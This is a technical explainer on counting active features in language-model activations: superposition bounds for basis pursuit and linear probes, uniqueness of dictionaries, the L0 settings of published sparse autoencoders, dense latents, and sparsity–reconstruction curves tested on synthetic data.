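Suppose three features have directions a₁ = (1, 0), a₂ = (0, 1) and a₃ = (0.6, 0.8), and the activation is x = (0.6, 0.8). We could explain x by a₁ with strength 0.6 and a₂ with strength 0.8, for a total of 1.4, or by a₃ alone with strength 1. Basis pursuit chooses a₃ because its total strength is smaller, and this is also the sparsest explanation. Projecting x onto the three directions would instead give 0.6, 0.8 and 1, as if all three features were active.

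The dictionary must have the restricted isometry property, which random directions have with high probability when d is large enough. Candès showed that it is enough for A to change the squared length of every vector with at most 2k non-zero entries by less than about 41%. Small errors in x then cause only proportionally small errors in z. Vompa (2026), in *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition*, notes a matching lower bound, so no algorithm can recover z this stably with substantially fewer dimensions.

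The logarithm comes from having to record which features are active. There are at least (m/k)^k possible sets, so with a million features and k = 100, identifying the set takes at least 13 bits per active feature. Without the stability requirement, about 2k entries could store the k strengths and their index numbers. Vompa points out that a slight error in an index would then replace one feature with an unrelated one, and that gradient descent would struggle to learn such a code.

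### Reading every feature with a linear probe

Basis pursuit solves a new optimization problem for each activation. A neuron in the next layer does something much simpler, starting with an inner product between the activation and a fixed vector of weights. Garg and colleagues asked how many dimensions a model needs if it must be possible to read every feature in this way. They give each feature i a probe vector bᵢ and require

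|bᵢ · Az − zᵢ| < ε

for every i and every z that has at most k non-zero entries, all between −1 and 1. They call this linear accessibility, and distinguish it from linear representation, which is only the assumption that x = Az.

The three directions in the plane show the difference between a probe and basis pursuit. Since a₃ = 0.6a₁ + 0.8a₂, any probe's reading on a₃ is 0.6 times its reading on a₁ plus 0.8 times its reading on a₂. A probe for the third feature should read 0 on a₁, 0 on a₂ and 1 on a₃, but if it reads 0 on the first two, it must also read 0 on the third. Its smallest possible error is about 0.42, even when only one feature is active at a time. Basis pursuit makes no error in that case.

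To show that k² log m dimensions suffice, Garg and colleagues use each feature's own direction as its probe. The interference in a reading is then at most kμ, as before, so a coherence of ε/k keeps it within ε. If we fill the columns of A with random entries of ±1/√d, the coherence stays below μ with probability at least 1 − δ when

d = (2/μ²)(2 ln m + ln(1/δ))

Substituting μ = ε/k gives d = O(k² log m / ε²). For a fixed k, the number of features can grow exponentially with the number of dimensions. But doubling k requires four times as many dimensions under this bound, compared with only about twice as many for basis pursuit.

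### Why better probes do not avoid the square

The harder part of Garg and colleagues' work shows that no choice of A and probes does much better. For fixed ε, they prove that d must be at least of order

(k²/log k) · log(m/k)

One might try to prove this by arguing that many directions in few dimensions must overlap. That is true, but it does not settle the matter, because a probe need not point along the direction of its feature. Garg and colleagues construct an example from nearly orthogonal vectors c₁, …, c_m, a\* and b\*:

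aᵢ = cᵢ + λa\*, bᵢ = cᵢ + λb\*

With λ = 3, any two feature directions have a cosine similarity of about 0.9, because they share the large component 3a\*. This component has little effect on the readings, because every probe is nearly orthogonal to a\*. After scaling the directions to length one, the coherence condition would permit only k = 1, yet linear probes can read many active features at once, so high similarity between directions does not prove that features are unreadable. This construction needs long vectors. Garg and colleagues show that if all directions and probes have length close to one, each probe must nearly align with its feature's direction.

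The proof uses the m × m matrix BᵀA, whose entry in row i and column j is the response of probe i to feature j. Its diagonal entries must be close to 1, and its rank is at most d because the activation has d dimensions. Rescaling the rows makes the diagonal entries exactly 1. A theorem of Alon then shows that a matrix with ones on the diagonal and such low rank must have a large off-diagonal entry.

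Garg and colleagues use Alon's theorem to show that if d is too small, every group of about m/4k features contains a pair in which one feature's probe responds to the other by more than ε/k. In a graph that links every such pair, no group of that size is free of links, so Turán's theorem implies that the graph has many links. Some probe therefore responds this strongly to at least 2k other features. At least k of these responses have the same sign, so if those k features are active with strength 1 and the probe's own feature is inactive, the interference exceeds k · ε/k = ε. This contradicts the requirement that every reading be accurate to within ε.

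The theorem does not specify the constant in front of the bound, and it requires ε to be larger than √5 · k^(3/2)/√m. With a million features and ε = 1/2, it covers k up to 36. Garg and colleagues consider this restriction minor because they expect k to be of order log m, which is about 14 here. The bound for k = 36 still holds for larger k, since a larger k can't require fewer dimensions, but the theorem does not show that the number of dimensions required keeps growing as k².

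### Adding a bias and an activation function

After taking an inner product, a neuron adds a bias and applies an activation function such as ReLU, which sets negative values to zero. This can remove small interference from the readings of inactive features, so we might expect it to lower the requirement substantially.

Garg and colleagues show that applying a nonlinear function σ to a linear probe's output does not help if the decoder must work for every active set. They consider features that are either on or off, and require only that σ(w · x + b) be positive when the feature is on and not otherwise. If σ is increasing, it preserves the order of the values w · x, so every activation with the feature on must have a larger w · x than every activation with it off. A plain threshold on w · x would therefore also separate them. A set of active features whose interference pushes w · x across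 that threshold makes both the neuron and the linear probe fail. The lower bound for thresholds is again of order (k²/log k) · log(m/k).

The encoder of a ReLU SAE has this form, and Vompa argues that standard SAEs are therefore subject to the limits of linear decoding. The result does not strictly apply to a TopK encoder, because it compares latents with one another, but a TopK encoder also relies on a single round of inner products. An SAE could therefore fail to identify the active features even with a perfect dictionary.

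These limits may be less strict for a language model. Garg and colleagues require all m features to be readable, whereas a layer with a few thousand neurons can use only a few thousand probes. Several layers together could also decode features non-linearly. Vompa cites a proof that transformers can do this, but adds that nobody knows how much language models actually do.

### Interference from a typical set of features

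The quadratic requirement comes from requiring success on every active set, including sets chosen so that all the interference terms have the same sign. In a typical set, much of the interference cancels. For random directions and k active features of strength 1, the interference on an inactive feature's probe is a sum of k overlaps, each with variance 1/d, so its standard deviation is √(k/d). This is the same as when checking a candidate direction against one activation.

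In the earlier example of 16,384 random directions in 1,024 dimensions, one rule is to count a feature as active if its reading exceeds 1/2. With k = 16 active features, the interference has a standard deviation of √(16/1,024) = 0.125, so an inactive feature crosses the threshold only if its interference is more than four standard deviations above zero. This happens about once in 30,000 readings, or one false positive for every two activations. With k = 64, the standard deviation is 0.25 and the threshold is two standard deviations above zero. About 370 inactive features cross it in each activation, nearly six times the number of active ones.

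A deliberately chosen active set could produce a false positive with far fewer features. For a typical probe in this example, the five largest positive overlaps with other features add up to about 0.57. If only those five features are active, the probe gives a false positive for a sixth.

Vompa turned the calculation for typical sets into a guarantee. For random directions, the probability that the interference on one probe exceeds t in absolute value is at most 2 exp(−dt²/2k). Applying this to all m probes shows that every reading is within ε, with probability at least 1 − δ, if

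d ≥ (2k/ε²) ln(2m/δ)

The required dimension now grows in proportion to k, as it does for basis pursuit. In simulations with d from 64 to 512 and k from 2 to 24, a Gaussian approximation closely matched the observed failure rate when failures were rare.

The table compares Vompa's formula with the earlier one for every active set. The values are for a million random directions, with ε = 1/2 and δ = 0.01. Both formulas give a sufficient number of dimensions, but fewer might be enough.

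| Active features k | Dimensions for all active sets | Dimensions for one given active set |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26,000 | 1,500 |
| 30 | 232,000 | 4,600 |
| 100 | 2,600,000 | 15,300 |

Vompa's probability is over the choice of dictionary as well as the feature strengths, while a trained model has one fixed dictionary. But if each active set fails for only a small fraction of dictionaries, then most dictionaries fail on only a small fraction of active sets. This still assumes that the directions are unrelated to which features fire together, and training may well violate that assumption. Vompa gives the example of "Christmas" and "December", which can have similar directions because they occur together. The interference then helps when both are present but could cause a probe to make an error on "Christmas in July".

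The variance of the interference is the sum of the active features' squared strengths divided by d, so one feature of strength 10 causes as much interference as 100 features of strength 1. In the example with k = 16, another feature of strength 0.1 would be smaller than the standard deviation of the interference, so a single linear reading could not reliably detect it. An activation can therefore contain many weak features that a linear probe misses, even when the number of strong ones is well within the limit.

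Decoders that work in several rounds can do better by identifying the strong features first and subtracting them. Vompa built SAEs of this kind and tested them on synthetic activations with 1,024 features in 128 dimensions, where extra rounds made them better at identifying the active features. Results on the language model Qwen3-4B were mixed. Vompa replaced the model's activations with reconstructions from SAEs that used 32 latents per token and measured how much the prediction loss rose. It rose by 0.10 with an ordinary TopK SAE, by 0.04 with one based on matching pursuit, which picks features one at a time, and by 0.13 with one that revised all its latents together over 16 rounds. Repeated decoding therefore helps only if the procedure suits the model's activations, and a lower loss does not prove that an SAE has found the model's own features.

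### Whether the activations fix a true count

So far we have taken the dictionary A as given. A different dictionary might describe the same activations with fewer active features, and the count would then depend on which dictionary we chose. Suppose every activation is a positive multiple of one of the three directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). With a dictionary of all three, one feature is active at a time. With only the first two, we can still describe every activation exactly, but multiples of (0.6, 0.8) need two features.

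Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, proved that, under certain conditions, this trade-off is the best that a smaller dictionary can achieve. They assume that some dictionary of M directions describes every activation exactly, using at most K features at a time with non-negative strengths. The dictionary must satisfy the lower half of the restricted isometry property (lower RIP), which means that for some fixed γ > 0,

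‖Av‖ ≥ γ‖v‖ for every v with at most 2K non-zero entries

They also assume that every set of K features occurs together, and that the strengths for each set vary independently enough that they don't all fit inside finitely many subspaces of fewer than K dimensions.

Peng and colleagues compare the original dictionary with any other that describes the same activations exactly, uses at most k features at a time and satisfies the corresponding lower RIP for 2k. They prove that k cannot be smaller than K. If k = K and the second dictionary has the same number of directions as the original, it is the original with its columns in a different order. If it has fewer than M directions, it must sometimes use at least 2K features. Earlier uniqueness theorems covered only dictionaries of equal size and equal k.

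The proof relies mainly on richness. The second dictionary has finitely many sets of k directions, and the subspaces they span must together contain every activation that a given set of K true features produces. Since finitely many smaller subspaces cannot contain all of those activations, a single set of k directions must span the K-dimensional space of those features, which is possible only if k ≥ K. When k = K and the dictionaries are equally large, the subspaces of the two dictionaries match one to one. If two sets of true features share exactly one feature, their subspaces then intersect in a line, and that line is a direction in both dictionaries.

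To analyze a smaller dictionary, Peng and colleagues link each true feature to the new directions needed to represent it. If k were less than 2K, any K true features would together use at most 2K − 1 new directions. Lower RIP also implies that any group of up to 2K true features uses at least as many new directions as it has features. A matching argument extends this lower bound from small groups to the whole dictionary, so the new dictionary would need at least M directions and could not be smaller.

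They also prove a second bound, which holds for almost every choice of true directions and depends on the fraction of directions missing from the smaller dictionary instead of on K. If the new dictionary has M′ directions, with M′ greater than d, it needs

k ≥ 1 + (d − 1)(M − M′)/M

With d = 1,024, removing a tenth of the directions would force some activations to use at least 104 features, which is more than 2K if K is 51 or less. Removing only one direction in ten thousand would lower the bound to about 1.1, which is weaker than the requirement of 2K.

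If a model met these conditions, its activations alone would determine K, the smallest k for which some dictionary with the required lower RIP describes all of them exactly. The z that the model's layers compute would then be the sparsest one that fits, so the two meanings of "the number of active features" would agree. But K is the maximum count over all inputs, and the theorem does not determine the average over ordinary text, which an SAE's L0 measures.

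The richness condition is very demanding. With a million features and K = 50, it requires more than 10²³⁵ sets of features to each occur with freely varying strengths. Many of these sets are impossible, such as any that contains both "starts with C" and "starts with D". If features could only be on or off, each set would produce a single combination of strengths, and richness would fail for any K above 1. Read literally, the condition fails for every language model with a limited context length, because such a model can process only finitely many texts and so produces only finitely many activations, which always fit on finitely many lines. The condition is better understood as an idealization of a very large and varied collection of texts.

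Some departures from richness change the count and others don't. Suppose a feature for "Canada" never fires without one for "North America". If their strengths vary independently, we can subtract some of the "North America" direction from the "Canada" direction and adjust the strengths to compensate. The activations and the number of active features stay the same, although the directions are no longer unique. But if the two features always fire together and in the same ratio, one direction can replace both, and nothing in the activations supports counting two features instead of one.

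The theorem also requires exact descriptions, and trained SAEs always leave some error. Peng and colleagues have a second theorem for approximate dictionaries that are too small to hold every feature. It guarantees that these dictionaries recover the most common features, provided that no feature always fires alongside another and that feature strengths vary smoothly. They tested its predictions on two text-embedding models. This theorem takes the correct K as given, so it cannot be used to find K.

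## How many latents fire in trained sparse autoencoders

Published SAEs for language models typically have an average of between 10 and 300 active latents per token, a number called L0. L0 barely changes with model size, from GPT-2 small, whose activations have 768 dimensions, to models with several thousand dimensions. This similarity may come from shared habits, because the people who train SAEs set L0 themselves.

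### From the first SAEs to Gemma Scope

Anthropic's first SAEs, described in *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken et al., 2023), used an L1 penalty and reconstructed the activations of 512 neurons in a one-layer transformer. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton et al., May 2024) applied the method to the residual stream halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model, with dictionaries of about 1, 4 and 34 million latents. It reported that fewer than 300 latents were active on an average token and that the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance of the activations. The unexplained part could contain many more features, so more than 300 features may have been active.

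The next month, *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour et al., 2024) described OpenAI's TopK SAEs for GPT-2 small and GPT-4. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan et al., 2024) then presented Google's JumpReLU SAEs for its Gemma 2 models, and Llama Scope provided a similar collection for Llama 3.1 8B.

Gemma Scope offers SAEs with several values of L0, but researchers often default to its "canonical" versions, which have an L0 close to 100. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) uses them, explaining that people believe they are reasonably useful. That study also needed transcoders, which resemble SAEs but predict an MLP layer's output from its input. Gemma Scope has no canonical transcoders, so the researchers picked some by hand, and those for the first 11 layers have L0 values between 70 and 115. Researchers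 can adopt a default L0 in this way without anyone measuring how many features are active.

### Releases since 2025

Gemma Scope 2, which Google DeepMind (2025) announced on 19 December, covers five sizes of Gemma 3, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) explain in *Gemma Scope 2* that every layer has SAEs with target L0 values of 10 and 100. Four layers of each model, between 25% and 85% of its depth, also have SAEs with targets of 10, 50 and 150. The model card *gemma scope 2 4b it* instead gives ranges of 10–20 for "small", 30–60 for "medium" and 60–150 for "large".

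McDougall and colleagues reach these targets by replacing the usual sparsity penalty with

λ · (2/L\*) · (‖f(x)‖₀ − L\*)²

where L\* is the target and ‖f(x)‖₀ is the number of non-zero latents. This penalizes counts below the target as well as counts above it. In the published formula the count is for a single activation, so the penalty also discourages the count from varying between tokens.

In tests on Gemma 3 1B, a higher L0 improved reconstructions without much effect on how interpretable the latents were, according to automated scoring. This is a reason to offer SAEs with a fairly high L0, but not a reason to choose 100 or 150 specifically.

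The Qwen Team's *Qwen-Scope* (2026) is a set of TopK SAEs for every layer of seven Qwen models, with k equal to 50 or 100. Five of the models are dense, and the other two are mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each token. For each dense model, the dictionary size is 16 times d at both values of k. For the mixture-of-experts models, the dictionary is four times as large when k is 100 as when k is 50.

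Some research SAEs follow other conventions for L0. *Adaptive Sparse Allocation with Mutual Choice & Feature Choice Sparse Autoencoders* (Ayonrinde, 2024) fixed L0 at 0.8% of the dictionary size. This implies an L0 of about 25 for the smallest dictionary and 197 for the largest, although all of them were trained on the same layer of GPT-2 small.

*Train One Sparse Autoencoder Across Multiple Sparsity Budgets* (2025) describes a single SAE whose L0 the user can set after training to any value up to 128. On one layer of Gemma 2 2B, it reconstructed activations at least as well as SAEs trained separately for each L0.

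| SAEs | Year | Model | d | Layers | Dictionary size | Type | L0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Templeton and colleagues | 2024 | Claude 3 Sonnet | not public | middle | 1 to 34 million | L1 | under 300 |
| Gemma Scope, canonical | 2024 | Gemma 2 2B and 9B | 2,304 and 3,584 | all | 16,384 and up | JumpReLU | about 100 |
| Bussmann and colleagues | 2024 | GPT-2 small | 768 | 8 | 3,072 to 24,576 | BatchTopK | 16, 32, 64 |
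| Bussmann and colleagues | 2024 | Gemma 2 2B | 2,304 | 12 | 16,384 | BatchTopK | 16, 32, 64 |
| Ayonrinde | 2024 | GPT-2 small | 768 | 6 | 3,072 to 24,576 | Mutual Choice | 0.8% of latents |
| *Train One Sparse Autoencoder Across Multiple Sparsity Budgets* | 2025 | Gemma 2 2B | 2,304 | 12 | 65,536 | TopK variant | up to 128 |
| Gemma Scope 2, every layer | 2025 | Gemma 3, 270M to 27B | 640 to 5,376 | all | 16k and 256k | JumpReLU | 10, 100 |
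| Gemma Scope 2, wider range | 2025 | Gemma 3, 270M to 27B | 640 to 5,376 | four per model | 16k to 1 million | JumpReLU | 10, 50, 150 |
| Qwen-Scope, dense models | 2026 | Qwen3 and Qwen3.5, 1.7B to 27B | 2,048 to 5,120 | all | 32k to 80k | TopK | 50, 100 |
| Qwen-Scope, mixture-of-experts | 2026 | Qwen3 30B and Qwen3.5 35B | 2,048 | all | 32k or 128k | TopK | 50 or 100 |

Gemma Scope 2 uses the same L0 targets for a model with 640 dimensions as for one with 5,376. An L0 of 100 is 16% of the dimension in the smallest model and 2% in the largest. The trainers chose these targets in advance, so the table is not evidence that the two models have the same true L0, though they could.

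Chanin and Garriga-Alonso surveyed the SAEs that appear both in SAELens, a software library for training and loading SAEs, and on Neuronpedia, a website for browsing their latents. Most of the listed L0s were below 100, which they consider too low. The survey counts each SAE separately, but a single release can contain hundreds that share a few settings. Qwen-Scope, for example, contains 544 SAEs but uses only two values of k. The survey is therefore much better evidence of which SAEs people can download than of how many teams independently chose a similar L0.

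### Variation between tokens

A TopK SAE uses the same number of latents on every token, so it can't show whether some tokens need more than others. In the BatchTopK SAEs of Bussmann and colleagues, the number ranged from one to more than 80 per token. At the same average L0, these SAEs generally reconstructed activations of GPT-2 small and Gemma 2 2B more accurately than TopK SAEs did. This is some evidence that tokens differ in how many latents they need, because letting the number vary should not have helped if every token needed the same number.

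A token's latent count is still not a direct measure of how many features it has. BatchTopK keeps the largest latents in a batch, so it can give an activation more latents just because the activation is longer. Ayonrinde's Mutual Choice SAEs select latents in nearly the same way, but Ayonrinde removed this effect by first scaling all activations to length one.

Some researchers leave out the start-of-text token, which needs few latents because its activation is the same every time. McDougall and colleagues excluded special tokens when they measured L0, and the Qwen Team removed activations of extreme length from the training data, many of them from the first token of a text. Leaving out the first token changes the average little unless the text is very short. If a 128-token text averages 32 latents per token and its first token uses one, leaving it out raises the average to only 32.2.

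Lieberum and colleagues replaced activations with SAE reconstructions and measured how much worse the model's predictions became. Predictions seemed to worsen slightly less for the first few tokens, particularly for the residual stream, but the measurements were noisy. Early tokens may be easier to reconstruct, perhaps because they have less context to represent. The measurements don't show how many latents fire on these tokens, since an SAE could make smaller errors with either more latents or fewer.

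### Latents that fire on many tokens

Some latents fire so often that they contribute noticeably to L0. If pᵢ is the fraction of tokens on which latent i fires, then

L0 = p₁ + p₂ + … + p_m

with m now the number of latents. A latent that fires on 40% of tokens adds 0.4 to L0, as much as 400 latents that each fire on one token in a thousand.

Gao and colleagues examined the most frequent latents in several SAEs for layer 8 of GPT-2 small. The top two were always the same. One fired on about 40% of tokens, more strongly later in the text, and the other fired on about 35%, more strongly earlier. The third fired on about 30% of tokens, with a large, nearly constant value on the first token of a text and smaller values elsewhere. Gao and colleagues could not interpret the smaller values but suspect they are interference from other directions that overlap with the first-token direction. If so,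 this latent adds about 0.3 to L0 but represents an active feature only on first tokens.

Ayonrinde found that firing rates in the SAEs released by OpenAI roughly follow Zipf's law, as word frequencies do. If we rank latents from most to least frequent, the rate of the latent at rank i is approximately

pᵢ = C / (i + β)^α

with α about 1 and β about 6.8 for GPT-2 small. We can use this to estimate how much of L0 comes from frequent latents. For a dictionary of 32,768 latents with an L0 of 32, the constant C must be about 3.8. The formula then predicts that 31 latents fire on more than 10% of tokens, and that together they contribute about 6 of the 32. It also predicts that the top latent fires on 49% of tokens, somewhat more than the 40% that Gao and colleagues observed, so the estimate is rough at the frequent end.

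*Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (Sun, Stolfo and colleagues, 2025) defines dense latents as those that fire on more than 10% of tokens. In the Gemma Scope SAE for the last layer of Gemma 2 2B, 21 dense latents raised or lowered the probability of next tokens that begin with a particular letter. These were 20% of the dense latents, so about 105 of the SAE's 16,384 latents were dense. Together, those 105 must add more than 10 to L0, which is at least a tenth of the total if this SAE has an L0 near 100, like other canonical Gemma Scope SAEs.

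Sun and colleagues tested whether dense latents are a by-product of SAE training by removing the subspace these latents span from the activations and training a new SAE on what was left. The new SAE learned very few dense latents. When the researchers instead removed the subspace spanned by an equal number of other latents, the new SAE learned many. Dense latents also persisted with longer training. They therefore seem to come from the activations, although this does not prove that each one is a feature of the model.

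Many dense latents come in pairs with nearly opposite directions. Latent activations in an SAE can't be negative, so the SAE needs two latents to represent a quantity that the model stores as either positive or negative along one direction. Such a pair increases the dictionary size more than it increases L0, because the two latents should rarely fire together. For example, a feature that is active on 60% of tokens could appear as two latents that each fire on 30%.

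Sun and colleagues could explain less than half of the dense latents. Some track the position of a token in its sentence, paragraph or text. Others lie partly in directions that barely affect which token the model predicts. At the last layer, 40% of the dense latents have more than a fifth of the norm of their encoder weights in the ten directions that directly affect the prediction least. Removing one pair of these latents made the model's predictions more confident, so at least some have a function. Sun and colleagues also suspect that some dense latents are mixtures of rarer features, and that others span the right subspace without matching the individual features in it. In either case, the number of dense latents active on a token would differ from the number of dense features.

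Dense latents also show the variation between layers most clearly. In Gemma 2 2B, their share of the dictionary fluctuates in the first five layers, but only among dense latents that fire on less than 20% of tokens. The share is stable from layer 5 to layer 23 and rises in the last two layers. Two SAEs at different layers can therefore have the same L0 even if frequent latents account for more of it in one than in the other.

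For Gemma Scope 2, McDougall and colleagues added a penalty on frequent latents that the original Gemma Scope lacked. They report that a strong version of the penalty eliminates every latent that fires on more than 10% of tokens. An L0 of 100 then requires at least 1,000 latents. If Sun and colleagues are right that many dense latents represent something real, an SAE trained with this penalty must either miss those features or spread each of them over several latents.

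### Comparison with random models and random dictionaries

An SAE can reach any L0 on any data, including data that has no features. The important measures are how well it reconstructs the activations with that many latents and how much better it reconstructs them than data without sparse structure.

A few latents from a large dictionary can partly reconstruct even pure noise. For example, we can use a dictionary of 16,384 random directions to approximate noise that is equally strong in all directions of a 2,304-dimensional space, the dimension of Gemma 2 2B's activations. If we pick the 100 dictionary directions that best match a noise vector and fit their strengths by least squares, we explain about 27% of its squared length on average. Real activations vary much more in some directions than in others, and noise with the same unevenness would be easier to reconstruct, so the right baseline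 for a real model is probably higher.

A randomly initialized transformer is a more realistic control, because it processes real text but has learned nothing. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) compares SAEs for trained and random models and finds that they score similarly on these metrics. A random transformer still receives a different embedding for each token, so an SAE can find latents that respond to particular words even though the model has learned no features.

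The study also compares both synthetic data in superposition and word vectors with Gaussian noise of the same mean and variance. For these comparisons, it plots explained variance against Hoyer sparseness, which measures how concentrated a vector's magnitude is in a few entries. A vector with many tiny non-zero entries can score as very sparse and still have a high L0, so the plots don't show whether data with real features needs fewer latents than noise to reach the same error.

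*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses a different control, in which the language model is trained but part of the SAE is not. Some of its SAEs kept their encoder or decoder at random values throughout training, and others let the decoder move only slightly. The paper compares these with fully trained SAEs on two layers of Gemma 2 2B and one of Llama 3 8B. All the SAEs had an L0 of 160, so 160 latents fired per token whether or not the SAE had learned its directions. The fully trained SAEs explained significantly more variance in all 30 comparisons. They did significantly better in only 21 of 30 on a probing task, which tests whether a single latent can identify a given property of the text, and in 20 of 30 on changing the model's behaviour by editing latents.

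## Sparsity–reconstruction curves, tested on data where the true count is known

A trainer can choose an SAE's L0 but not the reconstruction error that results, so we might hope to find the right L0 from the error. Suppose every activation were the sum of 11 orthogonal features, each with strength 1. An SAE with the correct dictionary and an L0 of 5 would omit six features and leave a squared error of 6. Each additional active latent would lower the error by 1 until it reached zero at an L0 of 11. A plot of error against L0 would therefore have a sharp corner at the true count.

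Published curves for language models have no clear corner of this kind. Experiments on synthetic data also show that when SAEs use fewer active features than the true count, one with a wrong dictionary can have a lower reconstruction error than one with the correct dictionary.

### How researchers draw and use the curves

Researchers draw a sparsity–reconstruction curve by training several SAEs that differ only in k or in the penalty weight λ, then plotting each one's error against its L0. *Rethinking Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoders through the Representation of Polysemous Words* (2025) gives a typical example, in which raising λ lowers L0 and increases the error. To compare two types of SAE, researchers draw a curve for each at the same dictionary size. They usually consider the type with the lower curve better, because it has less error at the same L0.

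*Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* used sparsity–reconstruction curves to argue for TopK over the L1 penalty. *AdaptiveK* (2025) used them to rank its own type of SAE above its competitors, with error measured as squared distance, unexplained variance or difference in direction. According to *SAEBench* (2025), a collection of tests for SAEs, these curves are typically the main evidence for a new type of SAE.

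Some curves measure how much the reconstructions harm the model's predictions. *SAEBench* gives the usual score, called loss recovered:

(H\* − H₀) / (H_orig − H₀)

H_orig is the model's normal prediction loss, H\* is its loss when SAE reconstructions replace the activations, and H₀ is its loss when zeros replace them. A perfect reconstruction scores 1. Replacing activations with zeros raises the loss so much that even a poor reconstruction can score close to 1. The largest SAE that Gao and colleagues trained on GPT-4 scored 0.982, but when GPT-4 used its reconstructions, it predicted text only about as well as a model trained with a tenth of GPT-4's compute.

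*SAEBench* describes a good curve as necessary but not sufficient for a good SAE. To explain why it is not sufficient, Gao and colleagues imagine an infinitely large dictionary with directions everywhere in the space. An SAE with this dictionary could reconstruct every activation perfectly with only one active latent, without having found any structure. We can test whether a good curve is necessary only on synthetic data, where we know the correct dictionary and can score it.

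### A scaling law with no corner

Gao and colleagues fitted a formula to the errors of TopK SAEs trained on GPT-4, with n latents in the dictionary and k active:

L(n, k) = exp(α + β_k ln k + β_n ln n + γ ln k ln n) + exp(ζ + η ln k)

Here L is the squared error divided by the error of always predicting the average activation. The fitted values are α = −0.50, β_k = 0.26, β_n = −0.017, γ = −0.042, ζ = −1.32 and η = −0.085. For a dictionary of 131,072 latents, the formula reduces to about

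0.50 · k^(−0.23) + 0.27 · k^(−0.085)

which gives these errors:

| k | Error |
|---|---|
| 32 | 0.42 |
| 64 | 0.37 |
| 128 | 0.34 |
| 256 | 0.30 |
| 512 | 0.27 |

Each doubling of k lowers the error by about 10%, whether from 32 to 64 or from 256 to 512, so no value of k stands out. A formula like this cannot have a corner, but it would have fitted poorly if the data had a sharp one. GPT-4 could still have a true count in this range, because the corner would become a gradual slope if some tokens have 50 active features and others 300, or if most active features are weak.

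The error also depends on dictionary size. According to the formula, an SAE with 128 times as many latents, about 17 million, reaches an error of 0.30 with k = 32, while the smaller SAE needs k = 256. We therefore can't find the count by choosing an acceptable error and reading off the k that achieves it.

The second term of the formula does not shrink as the dictionary grows. Gao and colleagues had not expected to need it, since a large enough dictionary can reconstruct anything, but the fit was substantially worse without it. They suspect that activations contain a component with little or no structure. To test SAEs on such data, they trained some with k = 32 on random Gaussian vectors of 768 dimensions, the same dimension as GPT-2 small's activations. The error fell as n^(−0.04), compared with about n^(−0.26) for GPT-2 small. Real activations therefore have structure that a larger dictionary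 can capture, but this comparison does not measure how many features are active.

The curves for GPT-2 small bend at k between 256 and 512. Gao and colleagues link the bend to a change in what the SAE learns. When k is close to d, the dimension of the activations (768 here), an SAE can do well by finding the k directions in which activations vary most and using them on nearly every token. They measured how often the 768 most frequent latents fired and found many dense latents, beginning around k = 256 and especially at k = 512. At k = 512, a larger dictionary also helped much less, and removing a single latent affected a wider range of the model's predictions. The bend therefore probably reflects how close k is to d, not how many features are active.

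### Synthetic data with 50 features

In *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders* (2022), Lee Sharkey and colleagues at the AI company Conjecture tested SAEs on data with known features. The data had twice as many features as dimensions. Some features fired more often than others, and their firing was correlated. An SAE with an L1 penalty recovered the features when the penalty's coefficient, λ, was within a range spanning almost a factor of ten. When λ was too low, the SAE reconstructed the data well but recovered the features poorly.

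Chanin and Garriga-Alonso later studied L0 directly with a synthetic model of 50 features in 100 dimensions. The feature directions are orthogonal, so there is no superposition. The most frequent feature fires on 34.5% of inputs and the least frequent on 5%, with random correlations between features. The reported true L0 is 11, but the listed firing probabilities add up to about 9.9, so at least one published figure must be slightly off.

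They trained BatchTopK SAEs with 50 latents at three values of L0:

- At 11, the SAE learned every feature exactly.
- At 5, every latent mixed in parts of other features, and the latents for the most frequent features were the worst affected.
- At 18, the SAE also mixed features, but many of its latents were still correct.

They then compared the SAE trained at an L0 of 5 with a "ground-truth SAE", whose encoder and decoder directions they set to the true features. At that L0, the ground-truth SAE had a mean squared error of 4.88, compared with 2.73 for the trained SAE. The trained SAEs had lower error than the ground-truth SAE at every L0 below 11. When L0 is below the true count, choosing the SAE with the better sparsity–reconstruction curve can therefore mean rejecting the correct dictionary.

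The comparison is slightly unfair to the correct dictionary. The trained SAE has a decoder bias, a constant vector added to every reconstruction, while the ground-truth SAE has a bias of zero. A bias could partly make up for omitted features by adding their average contribution. If feature strengths are typically near 1, adding a bias to the ground-truth SAE would close roughly a third of the gap, so most of the trained SAE's advantage must still come from its wrong directions.

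At an L0 of 11 or more, the correct dictionary has almost no error, because this data has no noise and the SAE can include every active feature. The curves therefore mislead only when L0 is below the true count. Nobody knows the true count for a language model, so we can't tell whether a published curve is above or below it.

### Starting too high or too low

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also changed L0 during training, moving it steadily to the correct value of 11 over the first 25,000 steps and then training for another 5,000. The SAE that started with an L0 of 20 learned the correct features, but the one that started at 2 still had many incorrect latents at the end, even though its final L0 was correct.

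They suggest that the latents learned at a low L0 are a local minimum, because training has adjusted them to reduce the error as far as the small budget allows. Training doesn't constrain the latents in this way at a high L0, where many different dictionaries can reconstruct the data well. If language models behave the same way, then when the true count is unknown, it is safer to start with an L0 that is too high and lower it.

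The relation between λ and L0 may be a better guide to the true count than the error is. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained JumpReLU SAEs on the same data, L0 stayed near 11 over a wide range of λ. Conjecture had observed a similar pattern in 2022, when the reconstruction error stayed roughly constant as λ increased and then jumped. The SAE recovered the features well in part of the flat region. A plausible explanation is that a moderate penalty can remove unnecessary latents without increasing the error much, but removing a latent that represents an active feature increases it much more. Conjecture's SAEs for a small language model behaved differently enough from those for the synthetic data that its researchers called for further experiments.

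### Why a wrong dictionary can have a lower error

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso explain the effect with an example of two orthogonal features, f₁ and f₂. Only f₁ is active on 40% of inputs, both are active on another 40%, and neither is active on the remaining 20%, so the true L0 is 0.4 + 2 × 0.4 = 1.2. Active features always have strength 1. The SAE has two latents but can use only one per input, the one whose direction best matches the input. The reconstruction is the projection of the input onto that direction.

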